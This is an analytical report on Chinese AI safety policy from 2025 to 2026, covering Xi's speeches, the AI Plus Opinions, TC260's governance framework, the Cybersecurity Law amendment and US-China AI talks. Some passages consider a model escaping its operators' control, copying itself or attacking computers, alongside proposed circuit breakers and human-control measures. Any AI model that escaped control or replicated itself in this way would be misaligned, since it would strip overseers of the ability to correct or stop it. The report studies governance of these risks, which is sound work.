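Emergency response begins when a warning comes true or an unforeseen accident happens. For AI it might mean suspending a service, cutting off a model's computing power, telling users, and keeping records so that investigators can find the cause. The plan's general rules would already apply to some of this. An organisation at the centre of an emergency must act at once to contain it and report truthfully to the local authorities, and officials may not delay or conceal the report. For extreme events that are unlikely but very dangerous, the authorities should raise the level of response "decisively"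 (果断). That provision would fit a model escaping its operators' control rather well, although the drafters did not mention AI there.

China's most celebrated models would be hard to deal with this way. DeepSeek lets anyone download R1, released in January 2025, and run it on their own machines. In an emergency the company could close its own service, but it could not recall the copies, many of which are abroad. The monitoring and warning for such a model would have to come before release.

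It was also unclear who would be in charge. The plan makes the Party's central cyberspace office responsible for incidents involving cybersecurity, data and information, and the Ministry of Emergency Management responsible for workplace accidents and natural disasters, but it assigns AI to neither. A leak of personal data from a chatbot would presumably go to the cyberspace office and an accident with a factory robot to the ministry. A model that began copying itself might look like a cybersecurity problem or something new. Xi told the Politburo that the systems should exist, but the readout doesn't specify who should build them.

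Standards committees handled the technical details. In January 2025 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, circulated a draft list of 24 existing and planned standards. The planned ones included standards on loss of control, risk assessment and the safety of AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks on their own. In March a committee under the industry ministry set out plans to have standards on risk classification ready in two to three years. Concordia AI could not tell whether work had begun on TC260's proposed guide to "guardrails" against loss of control.

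A readout can take a while to appear in such documents. The industry ministry quoted Xi's 2019 study session on blockchain, the technology behind digital currencies, in guidance it issued in 2021.

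## What specialists expected of the 2025 session, and what followed that year

Within days of the April session, outside specialists were disagreeing about whether rules would follow Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

### How specialists read the summary

In the DigiChina forum, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment gave the most weight to the passage on risk. He called it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date", because Xi had described the risks as unprecedented and had named measures against them. Singer inferred "imminent regulatory action" from those measures. He also thought the speech lent credibility to the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network of research institutions launched in February. In his view, the association was gaining real influence.

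His claim about Xi's directness is true of published readouts. But in the fuller text of the 2018 speech, Xi cited Stephen Hawking's warning about powerful AI, which is more direct than anything in the 2025 summary.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI agreed that some of the language was new, but thought Xi was amplifying existing priorities rather than changing direction. Their main reason was that Chinese standards bodies already had detailed work plans, and a speech by a top leader might not make them work any faster. They thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo had discussed the risks of the most advanced models.

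Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed since the 2018 session. AI research had advanced a long way, yet the summary did not mention generative AI, reasoning models or agents, and the lecturer came from an older branch of the field. She suspected that the leaders did not want to emphasise the newer issues, at least in front of outsiders. She also noticed how much space went to developing countries, and expected that theme to continue as the United States retreated from international leadership.

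Paul Triolo of the Asia Society thought the session was mainly about competition. In his view, the leaders saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat and were increasingly worried that Washington meant to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and use it against China. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, also put economic strategy first, but she thought China believed it could win by getting AI into wide use, without a race to AGI. The state would supply organisation and resources, and the market would deliver the breakthroughs. In *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), the consultancy Trivium China predicted a wave of central and local support, some of it wasted because local officials would blindly back hometown companies.

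ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor saw the influence of scientists who worry about AI's dangers. Both men who had lectured to the Politburo on AI had spoken about risk. The contributor likened Xi's chosen experts to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneers who now warn of its dangers, rather than to Yann LeCun, a pioneer who is sceptical of such warnings. The contributor also cautioned that study sessions usually consolidate existing policy, and that only actions would show whether the leaders were serious.

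### What would count as evidence

The readings differ mainly in emphasis, and several could be true at once, but each leads to an expectation about the rest of 2025.

| Reading | What it would lead one to expect |
| --- | --- |
| Singer | New binding rules on AI safety, and a bigger role for the Association |
| Wagner and Zhou | Existing plans continuing at much the same pace, with Xi's words added |
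| Toner | Familiar themes, little about AGI, more about developing countries |
| Triolo, Loke and Trivium China | Targets and money for chips and adoption, ahead of anything for safety |
| ChinaTalk | Catastrophic risk, the concern of these scientists, appearing in official policy |

Dates alone are a poor test of whether the session led to a rule. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard, became public on 30 June and took effect on 1 November. But the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China had issued it on 25 April, the day of the session, before anyone could have acted on Xi's speech. A first draft had been out since May 2024.

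Better evidence would be work that started after April, or wording that first appeared in the April readout. The table lists the main texts from the following months.

| Text | Date in 2025 | Wording on safety | Whom it binds | Under way before April? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li Qiang's speech in Shanghai | 26 July | Humans must control AI | No one | The principle dates from 2021 |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | 26 July | Risk testing, emergency response | No one | It follows the 2023 Initiative |
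| "AI Plus" Opinions | 26 August | Xi's three systems | Ministries and local governments | The programme was, the phrase was not |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September | Preventing loss of control | No one | It updates a 2024 text |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | 28 October | Risk monitoring, assessment and oversight | The state, in general terms | The amendment was, the AI article apparently not |
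| Proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan | 28 October | Xi's four kinds of rules | Party and government bodies | The five-year cycle required them |
| Study session on internet governance | 28 November | Order in online life | Officials, politically | Content control is much older |

A comprehensive AI law is missing from the table because China did not pass one in 2025.

### July: human control in a speech to foreigners

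Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025), he said that however the technology changed, it must remain a tool that humans harness and control. This was plainer than anything in the April readout, though the 2021 ethical norms and the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for AI to remain under human control.

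Li also named some dangers, which Xi had not done in the published summary. *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (Cao, 2025) lists them as machine hallucinations (false answers that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and "AI proliferation". None of these involves a machine escaping its operators, so the line about human control is a general principle without a specific scenario.

He also spoke of large language models, three months after Toner had remarked that they weren't mentioned in April, so the omission probably did not reflect ignorance.

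Much of Li's speech was about access to AI. He proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and offered to share Chinese technology with developing countries. *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation* (Sobhan, 2025) quotes his warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and reports that President Trump had, days earlier, announced plans to cut regulation. Toner's forecast about this theme came true within three months.

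The conference published a 13-point plan the same day. The official English text, *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), begins with two ideas from the April readout, that AI is an international public good and that it brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" along with its opportunities. It then gives the formula with "fairness" added as a fourth quality, as in China's diplomatic texts of 2023.

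Point 10 is about safety. The drafters wanted countries to:

- assess risks in good time, and manage AI by category and level of risk
- build a system for testing and evaluating AI risks
- share information about threats and develop emergency responses
- make AI easier to interpret and its services easier to trace

The plan proposes international work on emergency response, which had appeared in April as a domestic task. It drops the 2023 Initiative's clause on human control and mentions "controllability" without specifying who should have control. Li's speech that day addressed human control, but a government that later endorsed only the plan would not be explicitly endorsing it. The plan only "calls on all parties" to act, and it has no signatories or deadlines.

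### August: Xi's phrase becomes an instruction

The April session left its clearest trace in a policy for spreading AI through the economy. The State Council finished *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) on 21 August and released it five days later. Six of its 14 numbered sections are about using AI in areas such as science, industry and public administration. The other eight are about the support this will need, with safety last.

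| Text | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April readout | 构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
| August Opinions | 建立健全人工智能技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | establish and improve systems for AI technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |

The drafters added the word for AI and replaced "build" with "establish and improve", a stock phrase in Chinese policy. The ambiguous "technical monitoring" now comes directly after "AI", so it is slightly more natural to read it as monitoring the technology itself.

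Wagner and Zhou considered this three-part phrase new in April, so the State Council very likely took it from Xi's speech when it used the phrase in one sentence of the Opinions four months later. The session probably did not cause the Opinions, since the rest of the policy builds on the "AI Plus" initiative that Li Qiang announced in his annual report to the legislature in March 2024.

The sentence matters because it appears in a government order. Xi had told officials in April what he wanted, and in August the State Council addressed the Opinions to every provincial government and ministry and told them to produce tangible results. Opinions of this kind direct officials and do not create duties for private firms. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates the whole programme, but the State Council named no agency to run the three systems.

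The section also lists the risks of hallucinations, algorithmic bias and models whose workings nobody can inspect. These are faults in ordinary products, and the section does not mention loss of control. CSET's translation gives the section's subject as "security", although "safety" would suit this list better.

The Chinese text also contains the formula, but in the section on international cooperation, where it reads 确保人工智能发展安全、可靠、可控. The adjectives describe AI's development, as they did in the 2017 plan. Ministries evidently still felt free to vary the wording.

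The State Council aimed for more than 70 per cent take-up of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It set no figure or date for monitoring, warning or response, so officials whose superiors judge them on results have less reason to prioritise that work.

Chongqing's response shows how this affects local governments. On 13 December the city's government issued a plan to carry out the Opinions that promised to pass 70 per cent in 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and 80 per cent in 2027. That month, eight central bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, finished a further policy on factories, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026).

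### September: a longer account of losing control

The most detailed text on extreme risk came from two technical bodies under the Cyberspace Administration. On 15 September, the cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) and China's computer emergency response centre released a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework.

Jiang (2025) reports in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* that the new version repeats the 2024 warning that AI might one day compete with humans for control, and adds that the leap in intelligence leading to this could be sudden. The new version also goes further than the first in addressing this risk. TC260 added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. An appendix recommends a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and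 Singer, 2025) also identifies concrete mechanisms, such as "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

The right to halt an AI system, which appeared in 2021 but not in the 2023 Initiative, thus returned as an engineering measure. These controls would not work on downloaded copies of an open model. TC260 recognised part of this problem, warning that faults in open models would spread to everything built on them and that criminals could train malicious versions. It proposed assessing such flaws better, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. Three weeks earlier, the State Council had encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

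TC260 also added a warning that terrorists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and it wanted developers to keep sensitive material out of training data. It added five levels of risk as well, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A system's level depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. An early-warning system would need something like this scale.

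Two commentaries connect the Framework with the leadership's language. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle was meant to keep AI's evolution "safe, reliable and controllable" and to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab wrote on the Cyberspace Administration's website that the aim was to keep the technology under human control. These two experts, at least, took "controllable" to mean that humans control the machine. But they were explaining a technical document, and neither had authority to define Xi's phrase.

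The AI Safety Governance Framework was probably due for an update whatever the Politburo studied in April. The first version came out during the national cybersecurity week in September 2024, and the second came out during the same week a year later. The Cyberspace Administration's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, attributes the update to rapid advances in AI and does not mention Xi's speech. In the framework's preface, the drafters pointed to reasoning models and to small, powerful open models.

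The Framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States would. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risk. Sheehan and Singer also argue that the Framework is mainly for Chinese readers. The Cyberspace Administration launched it at a domestic event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a vaguer initiative on spreading AI. The domestic audience makes the Framework's warnings about loss of control harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

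### October: AI enters the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law. It was the first change since the law's adoption in 2016, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. One of the amendment's 14 articles adds an Article 20 on AI, while most deal with other matters, such as higher fines.

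The amendment had been on the legislature's agenda since 2024, as NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* records, so the session did not start it. The AI article was added late. Legislators first considered the draft in September 2025, and on 23 October a spokesman announced that the next version would include AI, as CCTV News' *全国人大常委会法工委:网络安全法拟增加促进AI安全与发展内容* (2025) reported. He called the article a "provision of principle" (原则性规定).

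Its wording changed again in the last few days. The table compares the safety part of the spokesman's summary with the final Chinese text.

| Version | Chinese | English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary of 23 October | 加强安全风险监测评估，创新并加强人工智能安全监管，促进人工智能健康发展 | strengthen monitoring and assessment of safety risks, innovate in and strengthen oversight of AI safety, and promote AI's healthy development |
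| Law of 28 October | 加强风险监测评估和安全监管，促进人工智能应用和健康发展 | strengthen risk monitoring and assessment and safety oversight, and promote AI's application and healthy development |

The legislators shortened the wording on safety and added "application" (应用). The change is small and may be mostly tidying, but application is the main theme of the "AI Plus" policy.

The vocabulary is closer to the Third Plenum's than to Xi's in April. "Safety oversight" (安全监管) is the 2024 Decision's term. The text includes monitoring but not early warning, emergency response or the formula. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* reports that the idea came from some committee members, local governments and members of the public. Any of them might have had Xi's speech in mind. The spokesman described AI in Xi's terms, as a strategic technology leading a new technological revolution, but Xi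 had been using that description since 2018, so it is weak evidence of a link to the April speech.

Article 20 is part of a binding law, but it would be hard to break because it describes what the state does and gives companies no new duties. In the English version in Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China’s Cyber Security Law in Effect*, the state "supports" research, "promotes" infrastructure and "strengthens" oversight. Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* found no mechanism for implementing the article, though it expected more specific rules or standards to follow. Article 20 gave regulators a statutory basis for such rules, which they had previously lacked for AI safety specifically.

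### The five-year plan and the missing AI law

The Central Committee held its Fourth Plenum from 20 to 23 October and adopted proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Xinhua released the full text on the day the legislature passed the amendment. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, singles out the proposals' call to implement "AI Plus" comprehensively.

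In one sentence on governing AI, the Committee asks officials to improve "relevant laws and regulations, policies, rules for applications and ethical codes" (相关法律法规、政策制度、应用规范、伦理准则), the same four items in the same order as in the April readout. Xi had told officials in April to "move faster to draft and improve" (加紧制定完善) these rules, but the Committee kept only "improve" (完善). The list now has more authority because the Committee as a whole adopted it, but the wording is less urgent. A separate passage lists AI, between data and biology, among new fields in which China should strengthen its national security capabilities. The three systems and the formula do not appear.

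Xi's call for speed might have helped the proposed AI law more than any other measure, but it had the least effect there. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 had listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature. Its 2025 plan, published in May, mentioned only work on legislation for AI's "healthy development", and the August Opinions use almost the same words. The State Council may have settled the plan's contents before the session, but nobody put the draft law back afterwards.

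Legal scholars had proposed such a law in March 2024, but their draft had no official standing. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) describes it as covering both the public and the private sector, giving special attention to "critical AI" and penalising violations. The legislature preferred a narrow change to an existing law, which its spokesman called a "small incision" (小切口). Geopolitechs had observed in September that the Cyberspace Administration was also in no hurry to issue new binding rules and kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

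By November officials were talking mostly about growth and online order. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that Wu Dong, the Cyberspace Administration's chief engineer, told a conference in Wuzhen that China would continue to prioritise AI development through 2030. On 28 November the Politburo held a study session on governing the "online ecosystem" (网络生态), the Party's term for content and conduct online. A month later the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. The rules would bind companies and address a concern in the September Framework that users may become emotionally dependent on AI, but they have little to do with the emergencies Xi had asked officials to prepare for.

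### Which readings held up

Wagner and Zhou came closest to predicting what followed. Nearly every measure of 2025 continued something officials had begun earlier, and the session's visible effect was on the wording. Its phrase "unprecedented risks" reappeared in July, its three systems in August and its four kinds of rules in October. Their doubt about speed was also justified, since the AI law was delayed and the Framework kept to its yearly date. The main exception to this continuity is Article 20, which was new, but its wording draws more on language from 2024 than on the session.

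Singer correctly predicted that Xi's measures would enter government policy, which happened within four months in the August Opinions. He was wrong that regulation was imminent, if regulation means new duties for AI developers. The Association's prospects also looked worse by September, when Geopolitechs expected Li Qiang's proposed world organisation to replace it as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That was one commentator's forecast, but it conflicts with Singer's.

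The documents support Loke's view of priorities more strongly than any other specialist's, since they set percentages and deadlines for adoption but not for safety. Triolo's emphasis on self-reliance fits the Fourth Plenum better than the "AI Plus" policy, which discusses chips in only part of one section and never uses the phrase *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), meaning free of dependence on foreign suppliers. The Central Committee gave technological self-reliance its own chapter and called for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) on integrated circuits. In July 2026, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026) found that promoting development had become the central theme of AI policy worldwide and that security had lost some emphasis.

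Toner's point about continuity still holds, except that officials did name language models and agents when they were writing policy rather than summarising Xi. But the "AI Plus" Opinions never mention AGI, which fits both her observation and Loke's view that China was not organising its policy around a race to build it.

ChinaTalk's theory about scientists is the hardest to judge. Catastrophic risk appeared in an official document in September, and a researcher from one of the Association's member institutions explained it on the regulator's website. But the 2024 version, which predated the session, had already included loss of control. Technical bodies were clearly listening to the scientists, but the risks named in the texts that bind officials were still hallucinations and bias.

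Singer's assessment had shifted by October. He and Sheehan wrote that China gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice", and that controlling political content would probably remain the main driver of its binding AI rules.

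## 2026: Xi speaks of loss of control and human control

At the end of 2025, the Chinese documents that covered AI escaping human control most extensively were non-binding and came from technical bodies. In 2026 Xi addressed the subject himself. He described loss of control (失控) as a danger of new technologies in January and of AI in July, and in the autumn he raised human control of AI with US President Donald Trump.

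### January: the words Xinhua left out

On 30 January the Politburo held a study session on "future industries". Xi listed the main ones for the new five-year plan: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and sixth-generation mobile networks. Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, gave the lecture.

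Xinhua's summary contains almost nothing about danger. In CSIS's translation, *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi tells officials to "guard against related risks" without naming any. The Party journal *Qiushi* published the full text of the speech four months later, at the end of May.

| | Readout, January | Full text, May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanisms | None | 构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系, build systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response |
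| Risks | 防范相关风险, guard against related risks | 前瞻应对技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用等新型风险, look ahead and deal with new types of risk such as loss of control of technology, ethical breakdown and misuse of data |
| Aim | Industries that are both free to grow and well managed | The same, and a good environment for innovation and industry |

Xinhua had reduced 37 characters to six. The phrase on the three systems is identical to the one Xi used in April 2025. He applied it to AI then, and in January 2026 he extended it to every technology on his list.

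The speech never uses the word for AI, although embodied intelligence depends on AI. "Loss of control of technology" could therefore mean a robot that doesn't respond to its operators or, equally, an engineered microbe that escapes from a factory. Xi gave no example, but he put loss of control first among the three risks, ahead of the more familiar problem of misused data.

The cuts probably don't show that Xinhua was hiding the warning. The full text is nearly twice as long as the summary, and Xinhua also removed Xi's remark that China had quite a few weaknesses, his call for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) on technologies that foreigners could cut off, and his complaint about local governments that "burn money" (烧钱) on fashionable projects. As with his 2018 speech on AI, Xinhua's editors kept a general reference to risk and dropped the particulars, so a danger's absence from a readout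 is poor evidence that Xi did not mention it.

The publication date is also weak evidence. *Qiushi* prints something by Xi in nearly every issue, and the warning takes up part of one sentence in the last of his five points.

### May and early July: diplomats and scientists

Loss of control was already on the diplomatic agenda by then. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering talks on three risks. According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, one of them was unexpected failures or loss of control. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, who publicly confirmed on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue but did not name any risks.

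On 8 July Xi addressed about 4,300 scientists and officials in Beijing, at a joint meeting of China's national academies and its association for science and technology. The last of his six points was about ethics and safety. In the full text printed by Hubei Daily (2026), he said that as "AI and other frontier technologies" spread faster, their "double-edged sword" (双刃剑) effect was becoming increasingly apparent. He had used the same image when speaking to the Politburo in 2018, but Xinhua left it out of the readout.

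Xi asked for clear ethical standards in AI and the life sciences, and for better risk analysis, early warning and emergency response across science and technology. He also asked for stronger protection for key sites and facilities, which suggests that he used *anquan* (安全) partly to mean security against intruders. The speech does not contain the word for loss of control.

Xinhua's summary of this speech, on the same newspaper page, omits both AI and the double-edged sword from the point on safety. In this case, readers could compare the summary with the original the same day. Xinhua's *Xi's speech at national sci-tech conference published* (2026) reports that a Party press published the whole speech as a booklet within a week, so the leadership evidently did not object to publishing the stronger wording.

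### 17 July: the Shanghai speech

Nine days later Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there since the event began in 2018 (Ma, 2026, *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*). Trump had just used a national broadcast to accuse China of the largest theft of election data in history. Moonshot AI, a Chinese rival of OpenAI, released a powerful model, Kimi K3, to coincide with the conference.

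Early in the speech Xi asked four questions, the first being how humans should get along with machines once machines begin to think. He then made four points. The first was about openness and growth, and the second, headed "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability" (强化风险意识，确保安全可控), was about risk.

The table traces the main expressions on safety in the official bilingual text.

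| Chinese | Official English | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 可信工具 | "trusted tool" | New |
| 内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks" | New |
| 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系 | "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | April 2025 |
| 滥用恶用 | "abuses and malicious use" | An older concern, not in the April 2025 readout |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | 2023 Initiative, and before that the 2021 norms |
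| 相关法律法规、政策制度、应用规范、伦理准则 | "laws, regulations, policies, mechanisms, application norms, as well as ethical principles" | April 2025 |
| 安全、可靠、可控 | "safe, secure and controllable" | 2017 plan, then 2018 and 2025 |
| 防范失控 | "forestall loss of control" | New for Xi on AI |

The new expressions have precedents in documents from a lower-level body. Xi's "trusted tool" and his call to forestall loss of control match the principle that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, added to its framework in September 2025. In 2024, TC260 had also distinguished between risks from the technology itself and risks from its use, which is close to "inherent and secondary". Xi's drafters were using the vocabulary of China's technical specialists, which had been missing from the April 2025 readout, though they may not have worked directly from the framework.

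Xi did not define "inherent and secondary risks". A natural reading is that inherent risks arise inside a system, as when a model gives false answers or behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and secondary risks come from its effects on society, such as lost jobs. Another translation, "intrinsic and derivative risks", on the website of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, makes this contrast a little clearer.

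A Xinhua commentary published two days after the speech listed technology ethics, data security and regulatory systems as examples of inherent and secondary risks, but did not say which were inherent and which were secondary. It explained "trusted" as ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable, which would make the new phrase a shorter name for the old formula.

In Shanghai Xi also combined two older passages. Laws and regulations, which had been separate from the three systems in April 2025, now came first in the same list, so law became one of the means of dealing with danger. But he was speaking to foreign governments, and the verb was weaker than it had been at home, "promote the building of" (推动构建) instead of "build" (构建).

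Xi mentions the four kinds of rules again in a later passage about China's own record. In April 2025 he had told officials to "move faster to draft and improve" (加紧制定完善) them. In July he said China was "continuously improving" (不断完善) them. The change in wording may not mean that he felt less urgency, since a leader is unlikely to tell foreigners that his own government is behind.

The formula is in that same passage on China's record, where Xi also compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. But he mentions human control in his advice to all countries. The 2023 Initiative had made this the duty of the companies and institutes that develop AI. In July, Xi named no one in particular, which broadens the principle but leaves unclear who would have to act on it.

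### What Xi said about loss of control

Xi used the term "loss of control" near the end, outside the point on risk. He said that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must keep it directed towards good ends, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve "measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施).

The official English translation drops the repeated "the faster … the more", which ties the need for safeguards to the speed of progress, and translates "promptly" (及时) as "constantly". In the Chinese, a country whose AI is advancing quickly has to keep its safeguards up to date. This claim is the closest Xi has come in public to describing why more capable AI might be harder to control.

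Xi does not explain in the speech how AI might escape control or what the measures are. The word "improve" (完善) implies that some already exist. He may have meant something like the circuit breakers and one-click control that TC260 had proposed for extreme situations, but "measures" could also cover ordinary regulation of companies and users.

The text on risk also stayed short. The second point has about 140 characters, and Xi uses roughly the last 40 to object to governments that stretch the idea of national security and put their own security above other countries'. The other 100 or so are about the dangers of AI, almost the same length as the safety passage of April 2025. Xi spent more of the speech on what China would offer. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and he announced that the World AI Cooperation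 Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier, now existed in Shanghai.

### How specialists read it

DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* collects the reactions of five analysts. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin thought "loss of control" was the most interesting novelty. The phrase is narrower than "controllable", which has several meanings, and she took it to mean AI systems going wrong. Xi had mentioned the risk in his January speech about technology in general, but this was his first known mention of it for AI specifically.

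She did not conclude that China's leaders worry about alignment, or getting AI to pursue what people want. The only hint of this she found was the word "inherent", which could refer to flaws in how models are designed. She contrasted this with an essay that the Party's main theory journal had published the day before the speech. If the essay reflects the leadership's thinking, she wrote, the Party is leaning towards a broad idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. People could lose that kind of control by handing over too many decisions, even if no machine disobeyed them.

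The Xinhua commentary mostly supports her caution. The dangers it describes in any detail are biased algorithms, feeds that narrow what people see, and misuse of data. But it also describes China as working to stop AI from slipping out of control and turning against human well-being (失控反噬人类福祉), which is hard to read as a remark about biased feeds.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She wrote that leaders used to put safety at the bottom of their remarks or mention it briefly alongside other topics, but that Xi gave it a prominent place in Shanghai. She argued that Chinese decision-makers could treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant concern while China's own models lagged, but that as those models approached the frontier, Beijing needed to engage with other countries' concerns if it wanted to lead. She mentioned the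 more than 200 researchers and former heads of state who had called in 2025 for binding international limits on AI. She left open whether the shift was "strategic or opportunistic".

The order of Xi's points fits the second part of her explanation better than the first. Risk was the last of five points when he addressed the Politburo in January, and the last of six when he addressed Chinese scientists in Beijing. Nine days later, before a foreign audience in Shanghai, it was the second of four. If safety had become a higher priority for Xi himself, one would expect some sign of it in his speeches to people he can give orders to. Those speeches did become more specific, which supports her explanation, but risk still came last.

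Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China focused more on the consequences for companies. Xi had encouraged open source when many observers doubted that Chinese firms could keep releasing open models, because training had become expensive and more powerful models are riskier to release. Schaefer read the speech as a sign that Beijing was not ready to give up open models, since their popularity could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She still expected tighter regulation, starting with more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release.

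These two expectations are in tension because developers cannot recall open models, so measures to prevent loss of control would have to work before release. A government serious about both goals would need demanding tests, particularly for open models. Arcesati mentioned press reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some open models, but she could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or about giving away know-how.

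Evidence from the following months bears on only part of Schaefer's forecast. TC260 released the third version of its framework by September, which shows that the technical work continued, but the framework is still only guidance. Xinhua's accounts of Xi's talks with Trump that autumn mention neither open source nor testing, and they don't show what Xi was telling Chinese regulators.

Much of the practical discussion at the conference was about AI agents. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard speakers ask whether agents should bear legal liability and whether humanoid robots should carry identity numbers from the factory until they are taken out of use. The Cyberspace Administration also released an initiative on governing agents. A register of robots would be a modest form of control, but officials could set one up.

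### September: Washington

The dialogue agreed in May had not yet begun by 21 July, when Reuters reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the first official talks on AI under Trump, according to Asia Times (2026). The subjects included models that could change the balance of military power, enable attacks on critical infrastructure or disrupt labour markets.

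Trump's position was very different from the one Xi had taken in Shanghai. Two days before their summit, Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control AI, which he had renamed "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’* that on the morning of 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. That description of China's position was at best incomplete, because Xi had called in July for better safeguards as AI advances.

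At the welcome ceremony a few hours later, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and keep it under control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They took opposing views, though, since Trump had called fears about AI a hoax earlier that month.

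Xi spoke of human control again in the talks that followed and in November. The phrase was nearly the same each time in English, but the Chinese wording varied.

| Date | Occasion | Chinese | Literal English |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 July | Shanghai speech | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| 24 September | White House ceremony | 确保人工智能发展始终受控于人、造福于民 | ensure that AI's development is always controlled by people and benefits the people |
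| 24 September | White House talks | 要保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 | humans must keep managing and controlling AI technology |
| 19 November | Shenzhen talks | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | ensure that AI always remains under human control |

In the *People's Daily*'s wording for the ceremony, people control the development of AI, which a government could achieve by regulating companies. Xinhua's readout of the September talks uses 管控 for "control", a word officials also use for managing disputes. The July wording concerns AI itself, so it is slightly closer than either of these to the idea of a machine that resists its operators. The differences may only be stylistic, and by November Xi had returned to the 16 characters of 2021 and 2023.

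Xi apparently did not repeat his July warning in his talks with Trump. Neither readout contains the term for loss of control or the formula, and the September readout uses *kekong* (可控) only about keeping disagreements between the two countries under control. The danger Xi named in those talks was misuse, which is easier to discuss with a government that denies the technology is dangerous in itself.

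The summit produced a channel for dealing with AI-related incidents, which both governments announced on 26 September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CCTV News added that the two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and had set the next round of talks for November. It also quoted the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd, who understood that the channel was already working.

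Such a channel is a form of emergency response between states. If a model in one country began attacking computers in the other, officials could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident before anyone retaliated. The channel's usefulness will depend on what counts as an "incident" and how soon a government must report one.

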